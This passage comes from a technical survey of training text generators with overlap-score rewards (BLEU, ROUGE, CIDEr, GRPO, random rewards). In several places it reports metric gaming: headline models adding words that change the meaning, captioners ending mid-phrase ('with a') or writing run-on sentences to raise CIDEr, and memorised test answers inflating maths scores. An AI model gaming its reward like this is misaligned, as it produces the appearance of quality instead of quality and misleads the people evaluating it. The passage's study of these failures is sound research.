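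| Training of the headline writer | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 13.01 | 8.16 |
| MIXER with ROUGE-2 as reward | 16.22 | 5.80 |
| MIXER with BLEU as reward | 15.1 | 9.32 |

Training on ROUGE-2 raised that score by a quarter but cut BLEU by more than a quarter, leaving it well below that of the model trained without a reward. Training on BLEU improved both scores. Ranzato and colleagues took this as evidence for training on whichever score will be used in the final test. That makes sense if the goal is a high score on a particular metric, but the fall in BLEU suggests that part of the ROUGE-2 gain may be metric gaming rather than better headlines.

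The difference probably comes from what each score penalizes. ROUGE-2 measures only recall, so extra words never lower the score and may add a match. Training on it therefore does not discourage unnecessary words. BLEU penalizes both unmatched words and short outputs, so a model trained on it must balance length against unmatched words.

One of the published sample headlines fits this explanation. The news item said that Indonesian police were close to identifying body parts found after an explosion outside the Australian embassy. With X standing for a word outside the vocabulary, the three headlines were:

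- **Reference:** indonesian police close to X australian embassy bomber
- **Maximum likelihood:** indonesian police close to X
- **MIXER:** indonesian police close to X parts of australian embassy

The maximum-likelihood headline contains four of the reference's seven word pairs, and MIXER's contains five because it adds "australian embassy". This raises ROUGE-2 from 0.57 to 0.71. BLEU for the single headline falls from 0.55 to 0.51 because the added words break up the longer matches. They also change the meaning, since the parts now seem to belong to the embassy. A longer, less accurate headline can thus score higher on ROUGE-2, though one example can't show how common such errors were.

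Ranzato and colleagues reported no human evaluation on any of the three tasks. They showed that a network can learn to raise BLEU or ROUGE by reinforcement learning, which nobody had demonstrated for these generators on this range of tasks, but not that readers would prefer the results. The evidence of better quality is stronger for the BLEU-trained headlines, because they improved on a score that was not their reward. However, both scores count shared word sequences, so they could miss the same flaws.

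### BLEU as a reward for chat models in 2025

Ten years later, researchers were training language models to follow open-ended instructions, usually with a reward model fitted to human preferences. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead used BLEU as the reward, with answers from other language models as references. BLEU seemed poorly suited to this task because a request for a story or advice has no single correct answer.

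They first tested whether BLEU scores matched human preferences, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For 889 prompts, they counted how often the user had preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score.

| Way of choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, reference from a very small model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 60.9% |
| Always the longer answer | 65.1% |
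| BLEU, reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |

A larger reward model, with 27 billion parameters, reached 77.6 per cent in the main analysis, though the introduction gives 75.6. BLEU did worse than picking the longer answer when the references were weak, but came within a few points of models trained to predict preferences when the references were strong. Good agreement required both BLEU's precisions and its brevity penalty, which fits the headline-generation result, where a reward based on recall alone lowered BLEU.

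Chang and colleagues trained their model with GRPO, a successor to REINFORCE. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and GRPO uses their average reward as the baseline. It also scales the updates according to how widely the eight rewards vary. Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, and trained on the 5,000 where the starting model's BLEU was lowest. The references came from an existing dataset, with 45 per cent written by people and the rest by language models.

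For comparison, they trained the same models with the 8-billion-parameter reward model, with random rewards, and by maximum likelihood on the reference answers. The figures are averages over four sets of test prompts, with another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Maximum likelihood on the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
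| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Developer's own tuned version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward worked nearly as well as training with the reward model on the larger Qwen model and slightly better on Llama, where maximum likelihood training beat both. The random-reward control matters because other researchers had found that random rewards could improve Qwen models at mathematics. Here, random rewards did little for the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so the gains from BLEU depended on what BLEU measured.

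Unlike Ranzato and colleagues, this team also had people judge the outputs. Two annotators compared 120 pairs of answers from two versions of the larger Qwen model, one trained on BLEU and the other on the reward model. The first annotator judged the BLEU answer at least as good in 67.5 per cent of pairs, and the second in 52.5 per cent. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the reward-model answer in the remaining 47.5 per cent. The annotators were co-authors, though they hadn't seen the outputs before and didn't know which model had written which answer. Their agreement was only fair. The comparison is reasonable evidence that training on BLEU had not ruined the writing, but weak evidence that the two rewards were equally good.

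After training with BLEU, the larger Qwen model began 27 per cent of its answers with "Certainly!" and the smaller one 52 per cent, although fewer than 1 per cent of the references contained the word. BLEU therefore did little to reward it. Training with the reward model produced a similar pattern with "Sure!", and Chang and colleagues suspected that GRPO was amplifying a tendency already present in the Qwen models. They removed these openers before showing the answers to the annotators.

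Part of BLEU's appeal is that it is quick to compute once references exist. Chang and colleagues found that it could score answers up to 48 times faster than their reward model. Filipek (2025), in *TensorBLEU*, sped up the calculation further by running it on the graphics processor that trains the model. For 256 outputs of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), this cut the time from 0.76 seconds to 0.019. Filipek checked that the scores matched those of a standard program, but did not test whether training on BLEU improves the text.

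Strong references could explain why BLEU worked better here than its history suggested. A reference from a capable model tends to contain the right facts in a suitable format, so overlap with it can reflect both. One user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The answer with the higher BLEU, 0.18 against 0.10, shared the figure 6.1 and the two language headings with the reference. BLEU gives the figure no more weight than the words around it, but an answer that gets such details right usually overlaps more with a good reference. Using several references helps further because an answer gets credit for wording that appears in any of them. BLEU did badly on mathematics, where two correct answers can look different.

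The training results support this explanation less clearly than the agreement test does. When Chang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model on references from different language models, the references from Claude and o4-mini produced results that matched the reward model's. But across all the sources, the correlation between a reference's agreement with people and the quality of the trained model was only 0.34. References alone also can't explain why BLEU did better than maximum likelihood on the two Qwen models, since both methods used the same references.

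The starting models had changed too. MIXER began with small networks that produced broken headlines, whereas Qwen could already write fluent answers, so BLEU was only needed to select among them. Training was also brief, with 1,250 updates from one pass through 5,000 prompts, four at a time, and Chang and colleagues did not fully explore longer training. The Chatbot Arena test compared answers from models that had never trained on BLEU. A model that trains on it for longer has more chances to find answers that match the reference's wording but not its substance.

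## Google's 2016 translation system and the constant-reward test

Ranzato and colleagues showed that training on BLEU raises BLEU, but they did not ask readers to judge the results. A year later, Wu, Schuster and colleagues at Google did so with a translator they were building for public use (*Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, 2016). They trained it on 36 million English–French sentence pairs and, separately, on 5 million English–German pairs, both far larger sets than MIXER's. The French model trained by maximum likelihood for six days on 96 graphics processors, and then for another three days with a reward.

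### GLEU and the mixed objective

Because BLEU works badly on single sentences, Wu and colleagues replaced it as the reward with a score they called GLEU. It lists every run of one to four words in the output and in the reference, counts the matches, and takes the smaller of two ratios:

GLEU = min(matches / runs in the output, matches / runs in the reference)

The reference "the cat sat on the mat" contains 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 18 such runs. For the outputs discussed earlier, the scores are:

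| Output | Matches | Runs in output | GLEU | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on the dog | 14 | 18 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| the cat sat on | 10 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| a cat was sitting on a rug | 2 | 22 | 0.09 | 0 |

Extra words lower the first ratio and omitted words lower the second, so GLEU needs no brevity penalty. The paraphrase now scores slightly above zero, so a closer paraphrase can earn a higher reward. But GLEU still scores the false sentence much higher than the paraphrase.

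The training program drew 15 translations of each source sentence from the model and used their mean GLEU as the baseline, subtracting it from each translation's score. This makes the better translations more likely even when the sentence is difficult and all of them score badly. GRPO, the method behind the BLEU-trained chat models of 2025, uses the same kind of average.

Wu and colleagues also kept a little maximum-likelihood training to make the refinement stable. For each sentence, the objective was

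0.017 × log p(reference) + expected GLEU

The gradient of the first term, 0.017 × ∇log p(reference), has the same form as a REINFORCE update. The human translation therefore gets the same weight as a sampled translation that scored 0.017 above the baseline. A sample that scores 0.1 above the baseline gets about six times that weight. Refinement continued until BLEU on held-out sentences stopped rising.

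### Higher BLEU without higher ratings

The single-model scores below are averages over eight models. The combined systems pool the predictions of all eight.

| Test | Before refinement | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| English–French, single model, BLEU | 38.95 | 39.92 |
| English–German, single model, BLEU | 24.67 | 24.60 |
| English–French, eight combined, BLEU | 40.35 | 41.16 |
| English–German, eight combined, BLEU | 26.20 | 26.30 |
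| English–French, eight combined, human rating (0 to 6) | 4.46 | 4.44 |

The German model had gained about 0.4 BLEU on the held-out sentences, but the gain disappeared on the test set.

People fluent in both languages compared and rated four translations of each of 500 sentences. An older phrase-based system averaged 3.87 and human translators 4.82. Wu and colleagues offered three possible reasons why refinement had not raised the rating: 500 sentences may be too few, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for people to notice, and BLEU may not match what raters value.

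The phrase-based system offers a rough estimate of how much refinement should have raised the ratings. It scored 3.35 BLEU points below the unrefined combination and its rating was 0.59 lower, a difference of about 0.18 rating points per BLEU point. At that rate, refinement should have added about 0.14 to the rating. A sample of 500 sentences may be too small to detect that difference if the ratings varied widely, and the paper gives no margin of error. The rate also may not apply, because a phrase-based system makes different kinds of mistakes. The ratings give no sign that readers benefited from the extra BLEU, but they don't rule out a benefit.

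Google's researchers left the reward out when they trained models on the company's much larger production data, because they doubted that the reward improved anything except BLEU. Those models made about 60 per cent fewer errors than Google's previous system.

Changes to beam search could produce part of the same BLEU gain without reinforcement learning. Beam search tends to favour short translations, because every extra word lowers the probability of the whole text. Google's version corrected for length and penalised translations that seemed to leave parts of the source untranslated. On the held-out French sentences, these changes raised the unrefined model from 30.3 to 31.4 BLEU, but the refined model only from 32.0 to 32.2. Refinement therefore added 1.7 points with plain beam search and 0.8 with Google's version. Wu and colleagues inferred that refinement had already taught the model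 to translate the full sentence without adding to it.

### The same gain from a constant reward

BLEU can also rise for reasons unrelated to the reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German–English translator twice from the same starting point. In the first run, the reward for each word was an estimate of the finished sentence's BLEU, and test BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. In the second run, every word received a reward of 1, and test BLEU rose to 30.72.

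A constant reward should have no effect on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline has none, but individual updates are not zero. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Drawing the likely word raises its internal score by 0.1, and drawing the unlikely one raises that word's score by 0.9. The rare large increases balance the frequent small ones only over many draws. In translation training, the same partial sentence comes up only a handful of times, and the chance that three draws all produce the likely word is about 73 per cent, so in most places the word that was already likely becomes more likely.

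Choshen and colleagues called this the peakiness effect. They measured it partly by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many words and low when it concentrates on a few. After training on the BLEU reward, average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82. To isolate the effect, they took 10,000 word distributions from a trained translator and applied one REINFORCE step with a constant reward to each. Average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85, although the reward carried no information.

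They cited earlier work on language models in which artificially sharpening the probabilities had brought gains similar to those from adversarial training, where a second network supplies the reward. Sharpening alone doesn't change how words rank by probability, so it cannot change the output of greedy decoding, though it can change the output of beam search, which compares the probabilities of whole texts. But training also changed the ranking. After training on the BLEU reward, the correct word ranked first more often and second less often, and the constant reward produced a similar pattern. An update on one sentence also changes the model's predictions for others, because they share weights, but the experiment did not establish how this raised BLEU.

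Choshen and colleagues had another reason to doubt that the reward was responsible. Their translator stopped learning when they subtracted a baseline that brought the average reward to zero. A baseline normally speeds up learning, as it did in their simulations.

### Words that training rarely reaches

The simulations measured how long REINFORCE took to correct a wrong word choice. They used a single softmax over 30,715 word pieces, with starting probabilities taken from a real translation model. The correct word earned a reward of 2, the ten words that were most likely at the start earned 1, and all others earned 0.

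The correct word became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it had started as the second most probable. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, roughly the number Choshen and colleagues estimated for real training. Learning was this slow despite a learning rate of 0.1, about a thousand times the usual value, and a noiseless reward.

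The starting translator already ranked the correct word first in about two thirds of cases. In the other cases, the correct word ranked fourth or lower about half the time, so REINFORCE would be unlikely to correct many of the remaining errors. Choshen and colleagues concluded that the reported translation gains probably came from adjustments among the few most likely words, which simpler reranking methods could make, or from effects such as sharpening.

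The simulated rewards were never negative and the program subtracted no baseline, so whenever it drew a likely but wrong word, that word became more probable. Some systems of the period were similar, but Google's subtracted the mean reward as a baseline. A constant reward would therefore become zero, and the reward term would not change the weights.

### A counterexample to minimum risk training

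Many translation researchers used a different method, minimum risk training, which Shen and colleagues had adapted to neural translators in 2016. The program draws a small set S of candidate translations and rescales their probabilities so that they sum to one within the set:

Q(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α, with the sum over the candidates in S

It then adjusts the weights to raise Σ Q(y) r(y), the average reward within the set. A candidate can gain probability within the set only if another candidate loses it, so bad candidates become less likely even when all rewards are positive. The exponent α controls how evenly Q weights likely and unlikely candidates.

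Researchers sometimes presented this as an approximation to maximising the expected reward. Choshen and colleagues disproved it with a model that has three possible outputs and one adjustable number θ, between 0 and 0.5:

| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | θ | 1 |
| b | 2θ² | 0 |
| c | 1 − θ − 2θ² | 0.5 |

The expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5θ − θ², which is highest at θ = 0.25. With two candidates per update, minimum risk training settles at about 0.295 instead. Raising θ makes both the best output, a, and the worst, b, more likely. When the two candidates are a and c, the update compares only those two and leaves out the probability that goes to b.

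The proof is sound, but the loss in this example is small. The expected reward is 0.5625 at the optimum and about 0.5605 where the method settles. Choshen and colleagues pointed out that describing the model with a different parameter can make the distance from the optimum arbitrarily large. This increases the error in the parameter but not the loss of reward. In their simulations with 20 candidates, minimum risk training sharpened the probabilities only slightly, but it had the same difficulty with correct words that initially ranked third or lower.

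### Translating a new kind of text

If the reward made no difference, there would be little point in training translation systems on people's preferences. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) suspected that Choshen and colleagues had tested the method on data the system had already been trained on, where it had the least left to learn.

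They trained two German–English translators by maximum likelihood, one on transcripts of talks and the other on WMT15, a general collection. They then trained both with a reward for translating talks, a domain that was new only to the second. The BLEU scores below use beam search keeping five partial translations. Sharpening is the increase in the average probability of the most likely word, relative to its starting value.

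| Second stage of training | Familiar: BLEU | Sharpening | New domain: BLEU | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 0% | 20.35 | 0% |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 1% | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 25% | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU reward, more varied sampling | 34.15 | 17% | 21.58 | 79% |
| BLEU reward minus average reward | 34.40 | 28% | 24.53 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 33% | 27.08 | 104% |

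In the new domain, the constant reward sharpened the probabilities more than any other reward but did not raise BLEU. With the same settings as the other runs, it made the translations worse, and the score in the table is apparently that of the starting model. A learning rate ten times lower kept the translations from getting worse, but the average gain was only 0.09 BLEU. Using BLEU as the reward raised the score by 2.3 points, and subtracting the average reward almost doubled that gain. The best version of REINFORCE gained 4.5 points, and minimum risk training gained 6.7. Maximum-likelihood training on the human translations of the talks gained 9.0.

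These results are strong evidence that the information in the reward can matter and that sharpening alone does not produce such gains. They contradict the finding that a baseline prevents learning. Training with a baseline or more varied sampling also moved more correct words out of the lowest ranks, so a low rank did not permanently prevent the model from learning those words.

On familiar text the comparison is less conclusive. The constant reward hardly sharpened the probabilities there, so its failure to raise BLEU does not show what sharpening would have done. The run with more varied sampling is a better test. It sharpened the probabilities less than ordinary sampling did, but scored 33.88 with greedy decoding, against 33.84. The differences are small, though, and the experiment does not establish why Choshen and colleagues gained 0.41 points from a constant reward and Kiegeland and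 Kreutzer gained 0.01. The two teams used different networks, data and learning rates.

Despite the counterexample, minimum risk training did best in both settings, even though it optimises a slightly different quantity. It had an advantage, because it learned from five translations of each sentence while the REINFORCE runs learned from one.

The two studies are compatible if the effect of a reward depends on how much the model has left to learn. A model already trained on the reference translations may gain a few tenths of a BLEU point for reasons unrelated to the reward, so a gain of that size is weak evidence that the reward helped. On new material, a model can gain several points, which a constant reward does not reproduce. Google's refinement was closer to the first case. Its baseline rules out the constant-reward mechanism, but the researchers ran no control with an uninformative reward.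 They also switched off dropout, the random disabling of parts of the network during training, when refinement began. Some of the French model's 0.97-point gain could have come from changes like this rather than from the reward.

Neither study asked people to judge translations, so Google's question of whether readers would find them better remained open. Kiegeland and Kreutzer concluded that rewards matter because training with a BLEU reward raised BLEU scores.

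### Random rewards for reasoning models

The dispute returned in 2025 with language models trained to solve mathematics problems. The reward is normally 1 if the final answer matches an answer key and 0 otherwise, and this method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this reward with much poorer ones, including a coin flip. They cited Choshen and colleagues among earlier work suggesting that such training brings out abilities a model already has.

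Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already trained heavily on mathematics. Before the reward training began, it solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| An answer earned a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| it was correct | 29.1 |
| it matched the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
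| a coin flip came up heads | 21.4 |
| it put something in the required answer box | 13.8 |

The effect was mostly absent outside the Qwen family. Two OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models gained little or got worse with the spurious ones. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition held after all the models' training data ended, the poorer rewards changed the Qwen model's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. Random rewards had also helped little when Qwen models were trained on writing tasks in *BLEUBERI*.

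The test could not use a constant reward, because GRPO's baseline would cancel it. Random rewards produce updates that would cancel out on average without a rule called clipping. GRPO can update the model several times on the same batch of answers. Once a word's probability has risen by a set proportion, often 20 per cent, a reward above average no longer pushes it up, but a reward below average still pushes it down. After a fall of the same proportion, only a reward above average still has an effect. With random rewards, clipping therefore pushes the word back towards its earlier probability on average.

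The effect of this correction depends on a word's probability. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the example of a word with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never leads to a push down. If its probability falls below the lower limit of 0.68, clipping leads to a push back up. A word with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so it can be pushed in either direction. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen choices the model already favoured, as the constant reward did in translation, though through a different mechanism. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the consistent improvement disappeared, and performance in separate runs rose or fell by chance.

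They also identified one of the habits that training strengthened, which was writing Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code, and those answers were correct more often than the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share above 90 per cent. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent, but the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8 to 15.2. Random rewards can therefore help when a model already favours a method that works well for it.

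A low starting score may account for much of the gain. In a later post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same researchers reported that an irrelevant prompt improved the untrained model's MATH-500 result by 19.4 per cent over the default prompt. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the standard conversation format substantially lowered the model's accuracy. Much of the apparent improvement from training restored the accuracy the model had without that format.

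Their main explanation for the rest was that the model had seen the test problems during training. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remainder exactly in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, neither model reproduced any of the remainders exactly. If the model has memorised the answers, making its most likely words even more likely can retrieve them.

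To rule this out, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and trained the model on 700 of each kind. The reward depended on how close the answer was to the true value, because exact answers were too rare to learn from. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave small, unstable improvements on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

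The completed test problems are convincing evidence of contamination. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that contamination caused the gains, because long calculations differ from MATH-500 problems in other ways. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the model's word predictions were less certain on the ten-step calculations, so clipping had less to strengthen. Random rewards would favour either a good habit or a memorised answer, since both can be highly probable.

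Later work has pursued both explanations. The revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards*, from February 2026, attributes the effect to clipping, although Shao and colleagues had originally left the exact mechanism open. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) instead identifies particular layers of the network as the source of a switch from reasoning to memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy, and warned that a model with low entropy can settle on poor solutions. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's translator had similarly become more certain of its words under a constant reward without translating any better.

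## Image captions and stories trained on overlap scores

Training on BLEU raised the scores of Google's well-trained translation models by a point or less, whereas reinforcement learning raised the main automatic score in image captioning by about a sixth. Captioning researchers also tried a wider range of overlap scores as rewards. Several of these scores rose while the text turned into fragments, endless sentences or strings of small words. Most of the work used MSCOCO, a collection of more than 120,000 photographs with at least five human captions each.

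### A score that gives more weight to rare phrases

The main score was CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed to measure how closely a caption resembles the way most people describe the picture. They pointed out that this differs from how much people like the caption.

CIDEr reduces words to their stems and lists the runs of one to four words in the caption. Each run k gets a weight:

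gₖ = (share of the caption's runs that are k) × log(number of images / number of images with k in a human caption)

In a collection of 100,000 images, the second factor is log 2, or 0.69, for a phrase that occurs in the captions of half the images, and log 1,000, or 6.9, for a phrase that occurs in the captions of only 100. The factor is larger for rarer phrases because a common phrase like "on a" fits almost any photograph, while "fire truck" describes what is in a particular one.

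For each run length n, the weights form a vector g(c) for the caption c and a vector g(sⱼ) for each of the m references. CIDEr compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for proportional vectors and 0 for captions with no runs in common:

CIDErₙ(c) = (1/m) Σⱼ g(c)·g(sⱼ) / (|g(c)| |g(sⱼ)|)

The final score is the mean over the four lengths. Both missing phrases and unmatched extra ones lower it.

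Vedantam and colleagues expected developers to train on the score and proposed a more robust version, CIDEr-D. It drops the stemming, so a wrong verb form no longer counts as a match. It clips the counts as BLEU does, and it multiplies each comparison by exp(−d²/72), where d is the difference in length. A six-word difference lowers the score by 39 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent for a one-word difference. The organisers of the MSCOCO test server adopted this version, according to *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015). On the scale most papers use, a caption identical to all its references would score 1,000, but good systems of the period scored around 100 because people rarely describe a photograph in the same words.

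When people judged which of two captions was more like the reference captions, the CIDEr score matched their choice 84 per cent of the time, given 48 references per image. With five references, the usual number in MSCOCO, an older score called METEOR did better than CIDEr on one of the two test collections.

### Self-critical training

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, used CIDEr-D as the reward for REINFORCE and took the baseline from the model itself. For each photograph, the program draws one caption y at random from the model and produces a second, ŷ, by greedy decoding. It scores both and moves the weights in the direction

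(r(y) − r(ŷ)) ∇log p(y | x)

Training makes a sampled caption more likely if it scores higher than the greedy caption, the one the model would produce in use, and less likely if it scores lower. The greedy caption's score is a valid baseline because it does not depend on the sample.

Suppose the model gives "bus" a probability of 0.6, "truck" 0.3 and "car" 0.1 after "a red". The greedy caption uses "bus" and scores 0.8. The sampled caption uses "truck" and scores 1.3, a difference of +0.5. The internal score of "truck" then rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.35, while "bus" falls by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and "car" by 0.05. With a step size of 1, far larger than in real training, the probability of "truck" rises from 0.30 to 0.44. If the sampled caption had scored 0.6, the difference would have been −0.2, and "truck" would have become less likely.

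On a local test set of 5,000 photographs, a simple captioner trained by maximum likelihood had a CIDEr score of 90.9 with greedy decoding and 94.0 with beam search. After self-critical training, it scored 106.3 with either. Beam search no longer helped, probably because training had compared each sampled caption with the greedy one and so improved greedy decoding directly.

Much more of this gain comes from the reward than from the new baseline. The same captioner reached 104.9 with MIXER's learned baseline. For a stronger network, scores averaged over four runs were 110.4 with no baseline, 113.2 with a learned one and 113.8 with the greedy caption as the baseline. The greedy baseline was attractive mainly because it was simple, requiring neither a second predictor nor a gradual schedule.

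On the MSCOCO test server, a combination of four self-critical models raised the best CIDEr score from 104.9 to 114.7. The earlier record came from a different system, so the 9.8-point gain doesn't isolate the reward's effect. On the local test set, combining four models of the same design gave 104.7 without the reward and 117.5 with it, both using beam search.

### From the greedy caption to the mean of the other samples

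Self-critical training soon became standard for captioning, and researchers applied it to summaries as well. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, replaced the greedy caption with further samples. The program draws K captions for each photograph, and the baseline for each is the mean reward of the others:

bₖ = (1/(K − 1)) Σ r(yᵢ), with the sum over all i except k

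Luo credited the idea to a 2016 paper by Mnih and Rezende, and Kool and colleagues also described it for sequence models in 2019. With five samples per photograph, this baseline raised CIDEr by 0.8 to 3.0 points over the greedy baseline on four network designs, and the updates varied less. After longer training, the average gain over five runs was only 0.6 points. With just one extra sample as the baseline, results were slightly worse than with the greedy caption.

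Language-model developers later used both baselines. ReMax subtracts the reward of the greedy answer, as Rennie and colleagues did, but with a different reward. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) uses Luo's formula, subtracting the mean reward of the other samples. GRPO, used in the 2025 experiments with BLEU and random rewards, subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, including the answer it is scoring, and then divides by the group's standard deviation. The table applies each rule to four captions, assuming that the greedy caption scores 0.6.

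| Reward | Minus greedy (self-critical, ReMax) | Minus mean of the others (Luo, RLOO) | Minus group mean | Group mean, then divided by spread (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.30 | +0.53 | +0.40 | +1.57 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.39 |
| 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −1.18 |

A group mean appears to break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the output being scored. The algebra shows that this is harmless:

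r(yₖ) − bₖ = (K / (K − 1)) × (r(yₖ) − group mean)

Luo's numbers are therefore the group-mean numbers multiplied by a constant, in this case 4/3, which has the same effect as changing the learning rate. The 15-sample mean in Google's 2016 translator was already equivalent, up to a constant factor, to the later leave-one-out baseline.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its numbers would stay the same if the four rewards were ten times closer together, while those in the other columns would shrink to a tenth (provided the greedy score moved closer too). GRPO therefore learns as much from a question when the rewards differ slightly as when they differ widely. Unlike self-critical training, it also clips its updates. The greedy baseline is the score of one particular caption, not an estimate of the average, so if greedy captions usually score higher than samples, as they did early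 in Rennie and colleagues' training, most updates are negative.

### Each reward scored on the other metrics

Rennie and colleagues also trained the simple captioner on each of four scores in turn. One was METEOR, which matches words in the output to words in a reference, including synonyms and words that share a stem. According to *Deep Learning Approaches on Image Captioning* (2022), it combines precision and recall, giving recall more weight. It also subtracts a penalty if the matched words are scattered. The first row of the table gives the scores after maximum-likelihood training, and the other rows give the change each reward produced.

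| Reward | CIDEr | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (maximum likelihood) | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Each reward gave the best result on its own score. The constant-reward experiment had suggested that gains in translation might come only from sharpening the model's probabilities. That cannot fully explain the captioning results, because the choice of reward determined which scores rose and which fell.

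Training on CIDEr raised all four scores, and Rennie and colleagues could not improve on it by mixing rewards. Training on METEOR raised METEOR by 1.8 points, only 0.4 more than training on CIDEr did, and lowered the other three scores, with CIDEr falling 10.4 points. Rennie and colleagues reported no human ratings, and agreement among four overlap scores is weak evidence that the captions improved.

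### Captions that stopped in mid-phrase

CIDEr could also be exploited. When Rennie and colleagues first trained on it, most of the gain came from fragments such as "with a" and "and a", despite the defences in CIDEr-D. Their scoring program left out the end-of-sentence mark, so it did not penalize captions for being unfinished.

Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, found that 46.4 per cent of one self-critical captioner's captions ended mid-phrase. "A tall building with a clock tower with a" scored 160.1 and "a man doing a trick on a skateboard on a" scored 146.5, both above the system's average of 101.8. When the researchers removed the incomplete endings, the average fell to 96.1. The maximum-likelihood version had scored 89.8, so the fragments accounted for 5.7 of the 12 points apparently gained through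 reinforcement learning.

Ending a caption with "with a" or "on a" raised its CIDEr score because many human captions contain these phrases, so adding them often creates a match. Naming the object that should come next is riskier, because a wrong noun creates rare phrases that match nothing, and CIDEr gives rare phrases a large weight. The one or two extra words change the length penalty very little.

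Rennie and colleagues solved the problem by treating the end mark as a word when computing CIDEr. A complete caption can then earn a match for "street" followed by the end mark, while a fragment ending in "a" earns almost nothing for its ending because human captions almost never end that way. They also found that the first end mark had to receive the reward, because otherwise the model learned to write run-on sentences. *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (2017) reported the same fault in video descriptions, such as "a woman is talking to a", and the same remedy largely removed it.

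Guo and colleagues restricted the model's choices instead. During training, it could sample a word only if the word completed a three- or four-word sequence that occurred at least five times in the human captions. This cut the average number of choices from more than 9,000 to 56 and eliminated the bad endings. With a stronger network and the four-word rule, the restricted model had a CIDEr score of 102.0. Ordinary self-critical training scored 105.7, or 100.8 after the fragments were removed. Despite the restricted model's lower raw score, volunteers preferred its captions in 400 of 1,000 comparisons covering 200 photographs. They preferred the self-critical model's captions in 251 and called the rest equal.

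The end-of-sequence token has also caused the opposite problem, where models end detailed captions too early. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) addresses this by penalising the token during training. Its explanation is that the penalty makes whole families of short captions less likely, so the model adds detail throughout the text and not only at the end.

### Captions that never ended

SPICE, another captioning score, compares the content of captions instead of their phrases. Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, used a parser to turn each caption into a list of objects, attributes and relations. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" yields six items: there is a girl, she is young, she is standing, there is a court, it is a tennis court, and she is on top of it. The program merges the lists from all the human captions of the photograph. It then computes precision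 P, the share of the new caption's items that are in the merged list, and recall R, the share of the merged list that the new caption covers:

SPICE = 2PR / (P + R)

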